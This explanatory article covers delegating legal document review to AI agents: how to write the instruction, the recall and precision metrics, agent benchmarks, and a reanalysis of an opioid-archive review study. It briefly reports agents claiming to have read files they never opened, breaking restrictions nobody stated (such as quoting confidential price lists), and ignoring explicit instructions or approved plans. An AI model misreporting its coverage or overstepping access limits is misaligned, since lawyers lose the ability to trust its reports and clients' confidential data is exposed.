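# Delegating Legal Document Review to AI Agents: How the Task Is Specified, How It Fails and How Failures Are Caught

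## What is delegated when an AI agent reviews legal documents

Legal document review means reading a set of documents to decide how each one, or each clause in it, bears on a lawsuit, a business deal or a contract. The reading is slow and expensive, and senior lawyers have always delegated most of it to junior colleagues and temporary staff. Over the past fifteen years or so they have also delegated some of it to software, and they now delegate it to AI agents as well. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to open, search and write files. A lawyer can describe a whole assignment in a few sentences and get back a finished memo or a sorted set of documents.

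These assignments come in three main kinds. The first is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents the other requests. The producing side searches its emails and files for responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the request. It withholds the privileged ones, chiefly confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. Suppose a dismissed employee asks for all communications about the dismissal. A manager's email to the head of personnel about the decision is responsive, so the company gives it to the employee's lawyers. If the manager also emailed the company's lawyer to ask whether the dismissal was legal, that email is responsive too, but the company withholds it because it is privileged.

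Due diligence is the examination of a company before someone buys it. The seller puts contracts, accounts and filings into an online folder called a data room, and the buyer's lawyers search it for anything that could change the price or stop the deal. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe a typical assignment, in which the reviewer must find every change-of-control provision in the data room for a fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. These provisions alter or end a contract when the company gets a new owner. One licence in the data room, for example, stops being exclusive once the sale goes through. The three work at Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, and their benchmark, LAB, contains about 1,250 such tasks.

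In contract review, the lawyer compares a draft with the client's standard terms. Suppose those terms make a builder liable for defects up to the full contract price, and the builder's lawyers return the draft with liability capped at a tenth of that price. The reviewer should flag the change and either restore the client's wording or propose a compromise that the client accepts. The LAB task list that Marten (2026) published as *harveyai/lab* includes a similar review of the other side's markup of a construction contract.

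### Who did the work before

In large lawsuits, first-level reviewers, often junior lawyers on short contracts, have usually made the first decision on each document, while more senior lawyers check a share of their work and decide the hard cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 RAND survey in which review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. (Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software.) It also describes a 1985 study in which David Blair and M. E. Maron tested experienced lawyers who believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents in a real collection, when the searches had found about 20%. People also miss relevant documents when they read the whole collection. In a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, human reviewers missed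 between a fifth and three quarters of them.

Associates, the salaried junior lawyers of a firm, have done most deal work and contract review. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) built a due diligence system with a German law firm, and they point out in *From Data Room to Report* that a seller's folders are an unreliable guide to their contents. Lawyers often have to open a document to learn what it is, which company in the group it concerns and which specialist should read it. The specialists can pull out the facts, judge the risks and write the client's report only after this sorting.

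Software took on a serious role in discovery with technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a program classifies or ranks documents, traditionally after learning from lawyers' decisions. In the older form, TAR 1, lawyers code a training set as responsive or not, and the program learns which language goes with which code. It then predicts the codes for a separate control set, which lawyers have also coded but which was not used for training. The lawyers code more training documents until the predictions match their own codes well enough. The program then scores the whole collection, and people read the documents that score above a cut-off. TAR 2, or continuous learning, has no separate training stage. Reviewers start reading, and the program re-ranks the remaining documents as they make decisions, usually putting those most likely to be responsive next. The team stops when responsive documents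 have become rare. US courts have allowed TAR since 2012.

### Counting what a review finds and misses

Four measures describe the result of any review that sorts documents into two piles. The counts below are invented.

| | Really responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Discarded | 200 | 8,600 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

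Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, which is 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of documents marked responsive that are responsive, which is 800 of 1,200, or 67%. Richness is the share of the whole collection that is responsive, which is 10% here, and it doesn't measure the reviewer's skill. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, which is 200 of 8,800, or 2.3%.

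Elusion looks reassuring much more often than it should. A reader who sees 2.3% may take it to mean that the review caught 97.7% of what it was looking for, but the two figures have different denominators. They are related as follows:

recall = 1 − (elusion × number discarded) ÷ (richness × size of collection)

Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a collection of a million documents with 10% richness, where the review discards 900,000 documents and elusion is 5%. The discarded documents then include 45,000 of the 100,000 responsive ones, so recall is only 55%. In the extreme case, a program that discards every document in a collection with 2% richness has an elusion of 2% and a recall of zero.

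In a live case nobody knows the true totals, so teams estimate them from random samples that people check.

### One prompt for every document

The simplest way to use a generative model for review is to keep the TAR 1 procedure and replace the trained classifier with the model. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what counts as responsive, much like the protocol that human reviewers would get. The model receives this prompt with one document at a time and returns a label for each, often with a reason and a quotation. Before the full run, the team compares the model's labels with human coding of a control set and rewrites the prompt until the two agree well enough.

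How much a lawyer delegates this way depends on who has the last word. The law firm Redgrave ran Relativity's generative tool over 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Judged against an expert's coding of a random sample, the tool reached about 88% recall, with 29% precision. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, recalculated the result on the condition that a document counts only if first-level reviewers had marked it responsive too. Recall fell to 59.5%, because those reviewers had rejected many documents that the expert wanted. The labels from the tool were the same in both calculations. (The sample contained just 73 responsive documents, so the 88% could really be anything from 78% to 94%.)

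In deal work, the same design produces a table with a row for each document and a column for each question. Thomson Reuters (2026) offers one that takes up to 10,000 documents and 100 questions. Hübers and colleagues select the questions by document type. Their system assigns each document to one of 72 types, and a lawyer can correct the assignment. The confirmed type determines which questions the model gets, so it answers different questions about a lease than about an employment contract. For each question, the model returns an answer, an explanation and the supporting passage with its page number. It labels the answer as copied from the text, inferred from it, or not found. A separate check looks for the quoted passage in the document, and a lawyer must review each answer before it enters the report. The evidence that this works is still limited. In two data rooms of 76 and 73 documents,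 the best model ranked the correct type first for 98% and 95% of documents, respectively. A person compared only 41 extracted answers with the reference, and all of them matched.

With this design, the model processes every readable document. A badly worded prompt therefore causes errors throughout the set, but they are regular enough to show up in a sample. The design is weaker at connecting information across documents. Suppose a contract contains a change-of-control clause and a later amendment deletes it. The model correctly reports the clause from the contract and the deletion from the amendment, but unless a person or another program connects the two rows, the table lists a risk that no longer exists. Hübers and colleagues say that matching amendments to their agreements remains to be done.

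### An agent that chooses what to open

An open-ended agent starts from an assignment instead of a stack of documents. The instructions in LAB average fifty words and read like a partner's request to an associate. For the software company, the agent must review the data room, identify the change-of-control provisions, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The data room holds eight material contracts along with other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, and the agent has to work out which documents matter.

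A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026), a study of 12,510 agent runs on LAB, lists these actions as reading, searching, executing code, writing, validating and editing. The harness carries out each action and adds the result to the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can work from at one time. The model then produces the next action, and the cycle repeats. In a typical run, the agent lists the files, runs a few searches, opens the files that look promising and searches again using what it has learned. It then writes the deliverable, which is the memo, table or set of coded documents that the lawyer expects, and ends the run with a short message reporting that the work is done.

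The agent's limited context affects all of this work. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes a simulated law firm with 9,288 files, which contain about 108 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. An agent cannot read nearly that much at once, so it must leave most of the files unopened when it searches them. Even smaller assignments are large compared with a chat. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a test of legal work with files, the leading model in November 2026 used 6.9 million tokens, took 29 minutes and cost about ten dollars per task.

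Agents have several ways to work beyond the limits of a single context. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), singles out planning, which splits a task such as due diligence into smaller goals, and memory, which preserves earlier findings that the model might otherwise lose in a long input. An agent can write notes to a file and reread them later, or pass parts of the job to subagents. These are further model runs that each start with a fresh context and return only their results. Harvey trains separate capabilities for large diligence jobs and for high-volume review tables, and its main model can call on either. The two designs therefore mix in practice, so an agent may decide halfway through a job to run one prompt on a thousand documents. Discovery products are moving in the same direction. *Everlaw Omni Brings Agentic AI to Complex, High-Stakes Legal Matters*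 (Sullivan, 2026), the vendor's own account, describes an agent that takes a question such as which executives knew about a problem, plans the work, builds and refines searches, analyses who wrote to whom and writes an answer with citations.

Unlike the table, an agent can read the amendment, go back to the contract and drop the risk from the memo. But nothing in the design guarantees that it will open both files, so someone has to check coverage, the share of the files in scope whose content the agent actually read. A memo is also harder to score than a set of coded documents, for which graders can calculate recall and precision. For a memo, they use a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The rubric for the software company has 57 criteria covering nine issues that its makers planted in the files.

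### Where a delegated review can go wrong

Trouble can enter through the instruction, the reading, the judgment, the product or the final report.

A short instruction leaves much unspecified. One task in the simulated law firm is to find which of the firm's intellectual-property matters ended in settlement. In *Recursa* (2026), a study of agents that learn from practice tasks, an untrained agent searched for words like "patent" and "trade secret" and returned eight matters instead of the expected seven. The firm had filed the extra matter, a restrictive-covenant dispute that included a trade-secret claim, under employment law. Whether it belongs in the answer depends on what the person asking meant by an intellectual-property matter, and a human colleague might well have asked them to clarify.

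When reading, an agent can miss a document because no search returns it or because the agent doesn't open it. It can also misjudge a document it has opened. *Recursa* also describes an agent looking for the firm's latest signed acquisition with a no-shop covenant, a seller's promise not to court other buyers. The agent searched for "no-shop" and later came across covenants headed "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", which can impose the same restriction. It treated only the clause with the literal "no-shop" heading as decisive, so it named a deal signed on May 20, 2025 and missed one signed on June 16. The agent had seen the relevant text but misjudged it, so more searching would not have fixed the error.

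Misjudgments can also spread, because an agent builds each step on the ones before. If it mistakes the company's lawyer for a sales manager early on, it may release every privileged email she wrote. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) call this trajectory collapse in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* and warn that one such mistake can invalidate a whole privilege review. They studied it in a simulation with synthetic documents, so how often it happens in real cases is still unknown. A model that sees each email separately may also misjudge some of them, but it does not carry a mistake from one email to the next.

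An agent can read the documents correctly and still produce deficient work, for instance by leaving a contract figure out of the memo or dropping a required section during editing. Geng and Liu traced roughly two thirds of all failures in their runs to five causes: missing facts; numbers and dates; the use of legal rules; the form of the deliverable; and coverage. The mix hardly varied across 24 areas of law.

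Finally, the agent writes a message reporting what it did. Some agents in the same study claimed to have covered sources that they never opened. A lawyer who uses that message to decide which files need a second look may skip files that nobody has read.

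## Writing the instruction: which documents, what standard, what product

The specification is everything the lawyer tells the agent about the task. It covers the scope (which documents to read), the review standard (what test to apply) and the deliverable (what to hand back). Lawyers leave much of this out when they brief a colleague, who knows the client, has seen the firm's earlier memos and can ask questions. An agent has only the instruction, the files and what it learned about legal work in training.

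### Which documents

Most scopes begin with sources and dates, such as three managers' mailboxes from January to June. The dates can be ambiguous. If a manager forwarded a two-year-old contract in March, the email falls within the period but the contract does not, so the instruction needs to specify which date counts. It also needs a cut-off or a rule for documents that arrive later, because *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI review in a live lawsuit, notes that new documents often keep arriving for months or years during a review.

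Attachments raise a similar problem. Suppose the manager in the dismissal case sends the head of personnel an email that reads "see attached", with a draft of the dismissal letter. An agent that judges each file separately would keep the letter but discard the email, which looks irrelevant on its own, and the employee's lawyers would not learn who sent the draft to whom. The lawyer can prevent this by telling the agent to judge an email together with its attachments. In deal work, a contract belongs with its later additions. For deals involving contracts for AI computing power, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises lawyers to read the full text of each material contract, with its amendments, order forms, exhibits and side letters, and not to rely on management's summaries. An agent needs the same warning, because a data room may well contain such a summary, and it is much shorter than the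 contracts.

The same email may also sit in ten mailboxes. Software finds exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, and discovery teams usually review the copies as a group. Drafts are harder, since a signed contract and its last draft may differ only in the clause that matters, so the lawyer should name the version that governs. The agent cannot read some files, such as poor scans and password-protected spreadsheets, and it should list these instead of silently skipping them. Before their test, Omrani and colleagues removed images and other files that they could not analyse as text, which left 133,638 documents. That is reasonable as long as somebody looks at the removed files.

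### What test to apply

A request for all communications about a dismissal leaves it unclear whether to include a calendar entry for the meeting, gossip between two colleagues, or the payroll form that stopped the salary. A definition resolves some of these cases, and borderline examples resolve more, especially if the lawyer gives a reason with each answer. The calendar entry might count because it shows who took part in the decision, while the payroll form might not, because the system generates one for everybody who leaves. The lawyer should also write down any exceptions, such as letting the agent ignore copies of the personnel file because the company has already handed it over.

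The rule for doubtful documents matters more than it may seem. Omrani and colleagues had their model score each document from 1 (not responsive) to 4 (very responsive), with 2 for borderline cases and 0 for documents that gave it too little information. They counted the borderline documents as responsive and the zeros as not responsive. Including the borderline documents adds reading time, but excluding the zeros can lose a responsive document without anyone noticing, so a cautious lawyer would have a person review the zeros.

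In a deal, the agent also needs a description of the transaction's structure, because the same clause can apply to one kind of purchase and not to another. Sidley's law-firm guide *Change of Control?* (2020) lists triggers other than a sale of shares, such as the replacement of more than half the board. Some definitions exempt a purchase by an affiliate of the target. Mayer Brown adds that whether a clause applies can depend on the governing law. In a reverse triangular merger, for example, a subsidiary of the buyer merges into the target and the target survives. Jurisdictions can differ on whether this transfers the target's contracts to a new party and so requires the counterparty's consent.

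### What to hand back

The lawyer should specify the report's format, which could be a two-page note or a table with a hundred rows. The lawyer should also name its readers, since a board wants to know whether to go ahead and the deal team wants clause numbers. If the report rates risks, the instruction should define each rating by its consequences. For example, "high" might mean that the other party can end a contract worth more than a given sum. Otherwise, two careful reviewers can agree on what a clause means and still rate it differently. Each finding should cite the file and clause so that a checker can go straight to the text.

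The deliverable should also list, file by file, what the agent did not read. Agents sometimes get this wrong, but the checker can compare the list with the record of files the agent opened.

### The partner's sentence and the grader's list

The change-of-control assignment in Harvey's benchmark shows how much an instruction can leave out of what the person giving it wants. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces what appears to be the same assignment. It is one 24-word sentence. The partner asks the reviewer to check the data room contracts and an internal memo for change-of-control and assignment provisions and to produce a "comprehensive deal team report". The only other guidance is the name of the output file.

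The graders look for much more than this. Grupen and colleagues split each of the nine planted issues into four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, a severity rating, the money at stake and a recommended action. The report must also add up the financial exposure, put all consents and waivers on one timeline, and reconcile the contracts' differing definitions of change of control. An agent that misses one criterion fails the task. The table separates what a deal lawyer would infer from the request, what the agent could find in the files, and what it could learn only by asking.

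| The graders expect | A deal lawyer would infer | The files reveal | Only the partner or client can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | The board will want one figure | Contract values, fees and repayment terms | Whether lost future revenue counts, and for how long |
| Consent timeline | Consents should arrive before closing | Who must consent, and the notice periods | When the client will allow anyone to approach the other parties |
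| Reconciled definitions | Contracts define the term differently | The wording, and which definitions the deal meets | Whether the client would change the deal's structure to avoid a trigger |
| Severity ratings | The worst risks go first | What each clause does | How large a loss the client regards as serious |

Much of this is fair to expect without asking for it. An experienced associate would know why the timeline matters, for example. Potomac Law's *Change of Control Problem Nobody Owns in M&A Until It's Too Late* describes buyers who read change-of-control clauses only after signing the letter of intent, when they have less room to negotiate and a problem they could have solved on day five has become expensive. Most of the rest is in the files, including the conflict between the definitions, which nobody could know about before opening them.

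Unlike the others, the last column can't be filled in by reading alone. Where the files don't contain the client's view, the people who wrote the rubric had to choose an answer. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi makes the general point on LawNext that the benchmark's standard for good legal work reflects choices a vendor made with its research partners. An agent that fails a severity criterion may have misread the contract, or it may have read it correctly and used a different scale.

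The benchmark's fifty-word average is deliberate: each instruction states what is required and leaves the agent to find out the rest from the files. This is a sensible way to test initiative. A lawyer with a real deal has no reason to set the agent that test, and could write something like this instead (the dates and thresholds are invented):

> Our client is buying all the shares of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. We plan to sign on 2 March and close on 30 April. Do not contact anyone outside the deal team or change any file in the data room. Read every contract in full, with its amendments, exhibits, order forms and side letters. Open every other file long enough to tell whether it matters. Use the internal memo as background, not as a substitute for the contracts. If a contract exists in several versions, rely on the latest signed one and list the others. Find every provision,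 whatever its heading, under which this purchase could change Crestview's rights, duties or costs. Examples are consent and notice requirements, termination rights, loss of exclusivity, early repayment of loans and payments to executives, but report anything else that would matter to a buyer. Decide whether a purchase of all the shares triggers each provision under that contract's own definition and governing law. If the answer is unclear, include the provision and explain both readings. Write a memo for the deal team that opens with a one-page summary for the board. For each provision, give the facts, a severity rating, the money at stake and a recommended next step, and cite the file and clause. Rate a provision high if it could delay closing or cost more than $5 million, medium if it could cost more than $500,000, and otherwise low. Add up the exposure, keeping one-off payments separate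 from a year's lost revenue. Put all consents and waivers on one timeline that counts back from closing. Compare the contracts' definitions of change of control in a table. End the memo with a list of files that you did not open, could not read or read only in part. After you look through the data room and before you draft, send me any question whose answer would change your findings. Ask later too if the files raise something you cannot resolve. I am available all day.

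This is about 340 words, fourteen times the length of the original sentence. Most of the additions are things that the partner already knows and can write down in ten minutes. Even the opening line resolves an ambiguity: Grupen and colleagues call the deal a "100% equity transaction", which could mean that the buyer acquires all the shares or that it pays entirely in its own. (The instruction above assumes the first.)

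### The human protocol as a prompt

Lawyers who manage large teams of human reviewers have long written instructions of this kind, at much greater length. A review protocol runs from a few pages to several dozen. It gives background on the lawsuit, defines what is and isn't responsive, lists the important people, terms and the subtopics to tag, and covers privilege and personal data. Senior lawyers put a lot of work into it, mainly because reviewers who work from a vague standard label similar documents differently. They revise it during the review as reviewers raise situations that the lawyers did not foresee.

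Omrani and colleagues, most of whom worked for Relativity or Redgrave Data, turned such a protocol into a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt included the definition of responsiveness, the people and terms, and the subtopics from the protocol in the lawsuit. They left out the sections on privilege and on redacting personal data because they expected these to distract the model, though a human reviewer can easily ignore them when judging responsiveness. GPT-4 saw one document at a time. They instructed it to cite passages that might make the document responsive, give reasons for and against, and then score the document.

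Senior lawyers on the case coded 547 sampled documents, and the researchers treated their answers as correct. By that measure, GPT-4 found 96% of the responsive documents (its recall), and 60% of the documents it marked responsive actually were (its precision). The first-level reviewers had a recall of 55% and a precision of 91%. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model, had a recall of 89% and a precision of 61%. Among the sampled documents that first-level reviewers had rejected and GPT-4 had accepted, the senior lawyers agreed with GPT-4 on 38 and with the reviewers on 52.

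The model had one disadvantage in the comparison, because it worked from the first version of the protocol while the human reviewers learned about the case as they went along. The senior lawyers could see both the reviewers' labels and GPT-4's output when they made their own decisions, which may have influenced them in either direction. The comparison also covered only one lawsuit. The result shows that a protocol written for people can work as a prompt with little adaptation, but not how much the protocol's detail contributed, because the researchers did not test a short prompt as well.

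### What agents do when something is missing

More recent experiments compare complete instructions with incomplete ones by removing part of the instruction and observing whether the agent asks, guesses or fails. The tasks come from software, databases and office work, and the models are all older than the leading ones of November 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to legal review.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish four kinds of missing information: the goal, the constraints, the inputs and the context. For a legal review, these correspond roughly to the deliverable, the review standard, the scope and the background to the matter. In one part of the study, they removed one or two details from each of 100 tasks that involved looking things up with software tools. With the full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three attempts.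 With the gaps, it solved 47%, and when it could put questions to a simulated user, it solved 78%. (The researchers had chosen half the tasks because agents always failed them without the missing detail, so a large drop was inevitable.)

Models differ in how readily they ask questions. On these tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A lawyer therefore can't assume an instruction was clear because the agent asked nothing.

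Asking also requires the agent to notice that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) planted three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 tasks, so that an agent could hardly succeed without asking about all of them. On database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. When Claude had to ask its questions from the task description alone, it identified 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. Most of the gaps became visible only once the work had begun, and those visible from the start tended to be contradictions in the instruction itself.

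This limits the value of asking an agent whether it has any questions before it starts. No reviewer, human or machine, can ask about two conflicting versions of a contract before finding the second one. But an answer can also come too late to help much. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at fixed points during the work. When the agent learned a missing goal a tenth of the way through, it succeeded on 78% of tasks, almost as often as with a full instruction. When it learned the goal halfway through, it succeeded on 44%, and when it never learned it, on 40%. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less even when it came early, but lost its value more gradually. The samples are small, but the difference for goals is large.

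Agents left to themselves rarely asked questions early enough. In 300 sessions with incomplete tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. For a legal review, it makes sense to specify the deliverable in the instruction, which the lawyer can do without seeing the files, and to have the agent look through the documents and report its questions before it writes anything.

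Unstated restrictions are more dangerous than unstated goals, because the finished work can look good even when the agent has broken a restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, in more than 20,000 runs. A run counted as successful only if the agent finished the task and respected its restrictions, such as staying out of protected files. The table gives the averages.

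| Instruction | Finished the task | Finished and complied |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 77% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 13% |
| Background or source missing | 21% | 19% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72% | 34% |
| Restrictions missing | 78% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is less surprising given that nobody had told the agents the rules they broke, but the hazard is real. Suppose a seller allows only a few named lawyers to see its price lists, and the partner forgets to tell the agent. An agent with access to the folder may read the lists and quote them in a memo to the buyer's sales team. The memo would look complete and show no sign of the breach.

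Answering the agents' questions would have done little to prevent such breaches. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in about 10% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a full answer, success would have risen from 13% to 37% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3% when the restrictions were missing.

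They also found that a missing goal leads to more useful questions than a vague one. Without answers, agents did better with a vague goal (25%) than with none (13%). With answers, the estimated order reversed, to 32% with a vague goal and 37% with none. Pu and colleagues similarly found that phrases like "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas leaving the detail out completely could make them notice that something was missing. "Material contracts" and "significant exposure" are the legal equivalents of such phrases. If a lawyer has not yet decided what counts as material, it's better to tell the agent that the threshold is still open.

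An instruction to ask when in doubt only partly solves the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information, and they turned to further training instead. The wording does have some effect. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for its questions or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and the answers raised its average score by 26 and 17 points respectively. A partner who begins the instruction with "I'm in meetings all day" may therefore get fewer questions and a worse memo.

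### What a longer instruction costs

These results favour detail, but detailed instructions take longer to write. A protocol of several dozen pages makes sense for a review of a hundred thousand emails, where each rule applies to every document and the team can try the wording on a small set first, but it makes little sense for eight contracts. People are also bad at writing down everything they know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators with a complete instruction in front of them conveyed all of it through a chat only 34% of the time.

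Adding rules to an instruction also makes it more likely that the agent will overlook one or that two will conflict. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested models on prompts with 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements and found that they neglected some requirements as the number grew. Some requirements also worked against each other, such as one for easily skimmed text and another about formatting. Legal instructions can easily conflict in the same way. If a lawyer asks for every doubtful clause in a memo of no more than five pages, and the clauses don't fit, the agent has to break one of the rules and may not say which.

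An agent may ignore even a clear and consistent rule. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct, collected from Reddit posts. In 13% of them, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and in another 11.5% it had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Most of the posts come from forums about coding tools, and people post about what annoys them, so these figures don't show how often agents behave this way. The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026.

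The most worrying drawback of a list for lawyers is that it can narrow the search. Suppose the partner asks for every clause that requires consent or allows the other party to terminate. That request covers most change-of-control provisions, but an agent could follow it perfectly and still miss the licence in the Crestview data room that stops being exclusive after the sale. The licence stays in force, so the clause that changes it fits neither description. A vaguer request for anything affected by the purchase would have included it. None of these experiments measures this effect, but lawyers know it from checklists for junior staff.

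The lawyer should specify the client's thresholds, the structure of the deal, the readers and the restrictions, because the agent cannot discover these itself. Huang and colleagues advise users to begin with the restrictions, meaning which actions the agent may take and which data it may open, because agents rarely ask about them. The lawyer can leave the list of issues open by stating the purpose, such as finding "every provision under which this purchase could change Crestview's rights, duties or costs", and then giving examples. A protocol for a hundred thousand emails needs tighter definitions, because the aim there is to treat similar documents alike, and a model that sees one email at a time cannot check how it labelled the others.

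## When the lawyer and the agent disagree about relevance

An agent can understand every document in scope and still return the wrong set. Suppose that three weeks before the dismissal, the manager emails the head of personnel to ask how much notice the company owes "someone on my team". The company's lawyer would treat this email as being about the dismissal, since it suggests that the manager had already decided. If the prompt is to find documents "discussing the dismissal", the agent may well discard the email, because it names nobody and mentions no dismissal. The prompt defines relevance more narrowly than the lawyer does, and the agent will apply that definition to every similar email in the collection.

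The answer key used to test such a review also reflects somebody's idea of relevance, so published accuracy figures are harder to interpret than they look. The Redgrave study of the opioid archive is especially useful because a prompt writer, a team of first-level reviewers and an expert all applied the same relevance test to the same documents. The firm then gave its data to outside researchers, who interpreted the results quite differently.

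### Two reviews of the same archive

Robert Keeling and three colleagues published the study in June 2026. Their 45,004 documents came from the records of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, and they chose a demanding test of responsiveness. *Results Are In*, Keeling's summary on Relativity's website, explains that a responsive document had to contain evidence about compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard of federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids, sales or promotion was not enough. A message about hiding visits to doctors from the compliance department would probably pass this test, but a plan for the visits probably would not.

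In one review, Relativity's generative tool, aiR for Review, labelled every document from a prompt, which took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time. In the other, the managed review, 24 people worked 1,123 hours over seven business days. They coded 34,409 documents in an order chosen by Relativity's continuous-learning software. (Reviewers later coded the remaining 10,595, so every document has a human decision.) An expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's output and marked 73 as responsive.

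The reported percentages are easier to weigh as counts within that sample:

| | Generative tool | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Expert agreed | 64 | 47 |
| Expert disagreed | 160 | 73 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

The tool found 17 more of the 73 documents the expert had judged responsive than the managed review did, but it also marked 87 more that he had rejected, about five for each extra one he wanted. Across the whole set, the tool would have missed roughly 400 responsive documents and marked about 10,100 documents in total, while the managed review would have missed roughly 1,200 and marked about 5,400.

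Keeling considers this a good trade in many high-stakes matters, where a single missed document can change the case. That is reasonable, but somebody has to deal with the unwanted documents. If the company hands over everything the tool marked, its opponent receives about 7,200 documents that the expert would have kept back. If people read the marked documents first, working at the managed team's rate of 30 to 40 documents an hour would add 250 to 330 hours to the original 18. The rate depends on whether the team's reported hours include the later coding.

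### Who has the last word

Those readers would also bring their own idea of relevance. In the managed review, the first-level reviewers had the last word, whereas in the generative review the tool's label was final. Cormack and Grossman, whose reanalysis appeared in October 2026, argue that the two recall figures therefore describe different tasks. They calculated recall for both kinds of software under both rules:

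| | First-level reviewers have the last word | Software has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Generative tool | 59.5% | 87.7% |
| Continuous learning | 64.4% | 97.2% |

Redgrave's headline compared the generative tool's 87.7% recall with the managed review's 64.4%, but the two figures come from different columns. Within either column, the generative tool has no advantage in recall. The continuous-learning software showed reviewers about 71 of the 73 documents the expert had judged relevant, and they rejected 24 of those. Nearly all the relevant documents that the managed review missed were therefore ones that reviewers had seen and rejected.

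The team's own quality check did not reveal this. Neil Cameron, a legal technology analyst, reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the check put the managed review's recall at 100%. The check used the usual method of sampling documents that the review had set aside, and it could not catch a reviewer who wrongly rejected a responsive document. Such mistakes also became training data for the software. The Redgrave lawyers attribute the 64% to this team and set-up, not to continuous learning in general.

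The 97.2% also needs some caution, because reaching it would require the company to hand over all 34,409 documents the software had queued for reading. That is three quarters of the set, and only about 9% of those documents would be responsive. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that using the software this way would probably be disproportionate. A fairer comparison is with S-CAL, a learning method that trains on a limited sample of coded documents and then ranks the rest. They trained it on 2,000 of the first-level reviewers' decisions, and it roughly matched the generative tool at both of the settings a lawyer could sensibly use. The training took seconds on an ordinary computer, but a team working at the pace of the managed review would need 50 to 65 hours to code those 2,000 documents, which is more human time than the prompt took.

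The choice of settings matters because the generative tool sorts documents into a few categories. A lawyer can include the borderline documents or leave them out, but cannot choose a point in between. The older methods produce a ranked list, so the lawyer can stop anywhere and estimate how many more responsive documents reviewing another thousand would find. Cormack and Grossman see this as a practical advantage, since courts expect the effort of a review to be proportionate to what it is likely to find.

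The two sides also disagree about why the tool's precision was low. The Redgrave lawyers attribute it to the set's richness, which was about 7%, while they describe the design target as 20% to 25%. Cormack and Grossman found no guidance or experiment to support this explanation. They add that if it were true, the tool would do even worse on the full Mallinckrodt collection of 1.4 million documents, where responsive documents are probably rarer. In a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, older software reached precision between 67% and 88% on requests with a richness of 1.5% or less. Those requests may have been easier, but the results show that low richness does not always lead to low precision.

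Both sides stand to gain from their conclusions. Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL, and Relativity, which published Keeling's summary, sells the generative tool. But their findings are compatible. The Redgrave study shows that a lawyer can explain a difficult legal test in a prompt well enough for software to find most of the documents an expert wants. The reanalysis shows that this does not make the tool better than older software, because the human reviewers were the ones who missed documents in the managed review.

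Both findings also rest on one lawsuit's subject, one team and one prompt. Redgrave has kept the prompt confidential, so nobody outside the firm can check which instructions led the tool to accept so much. The opioid litigation was widely publicized, and a model trained on the coverage may have had more information about the subject than it would have about an ordinary client's dispute.

### Measuring how far two readers differ

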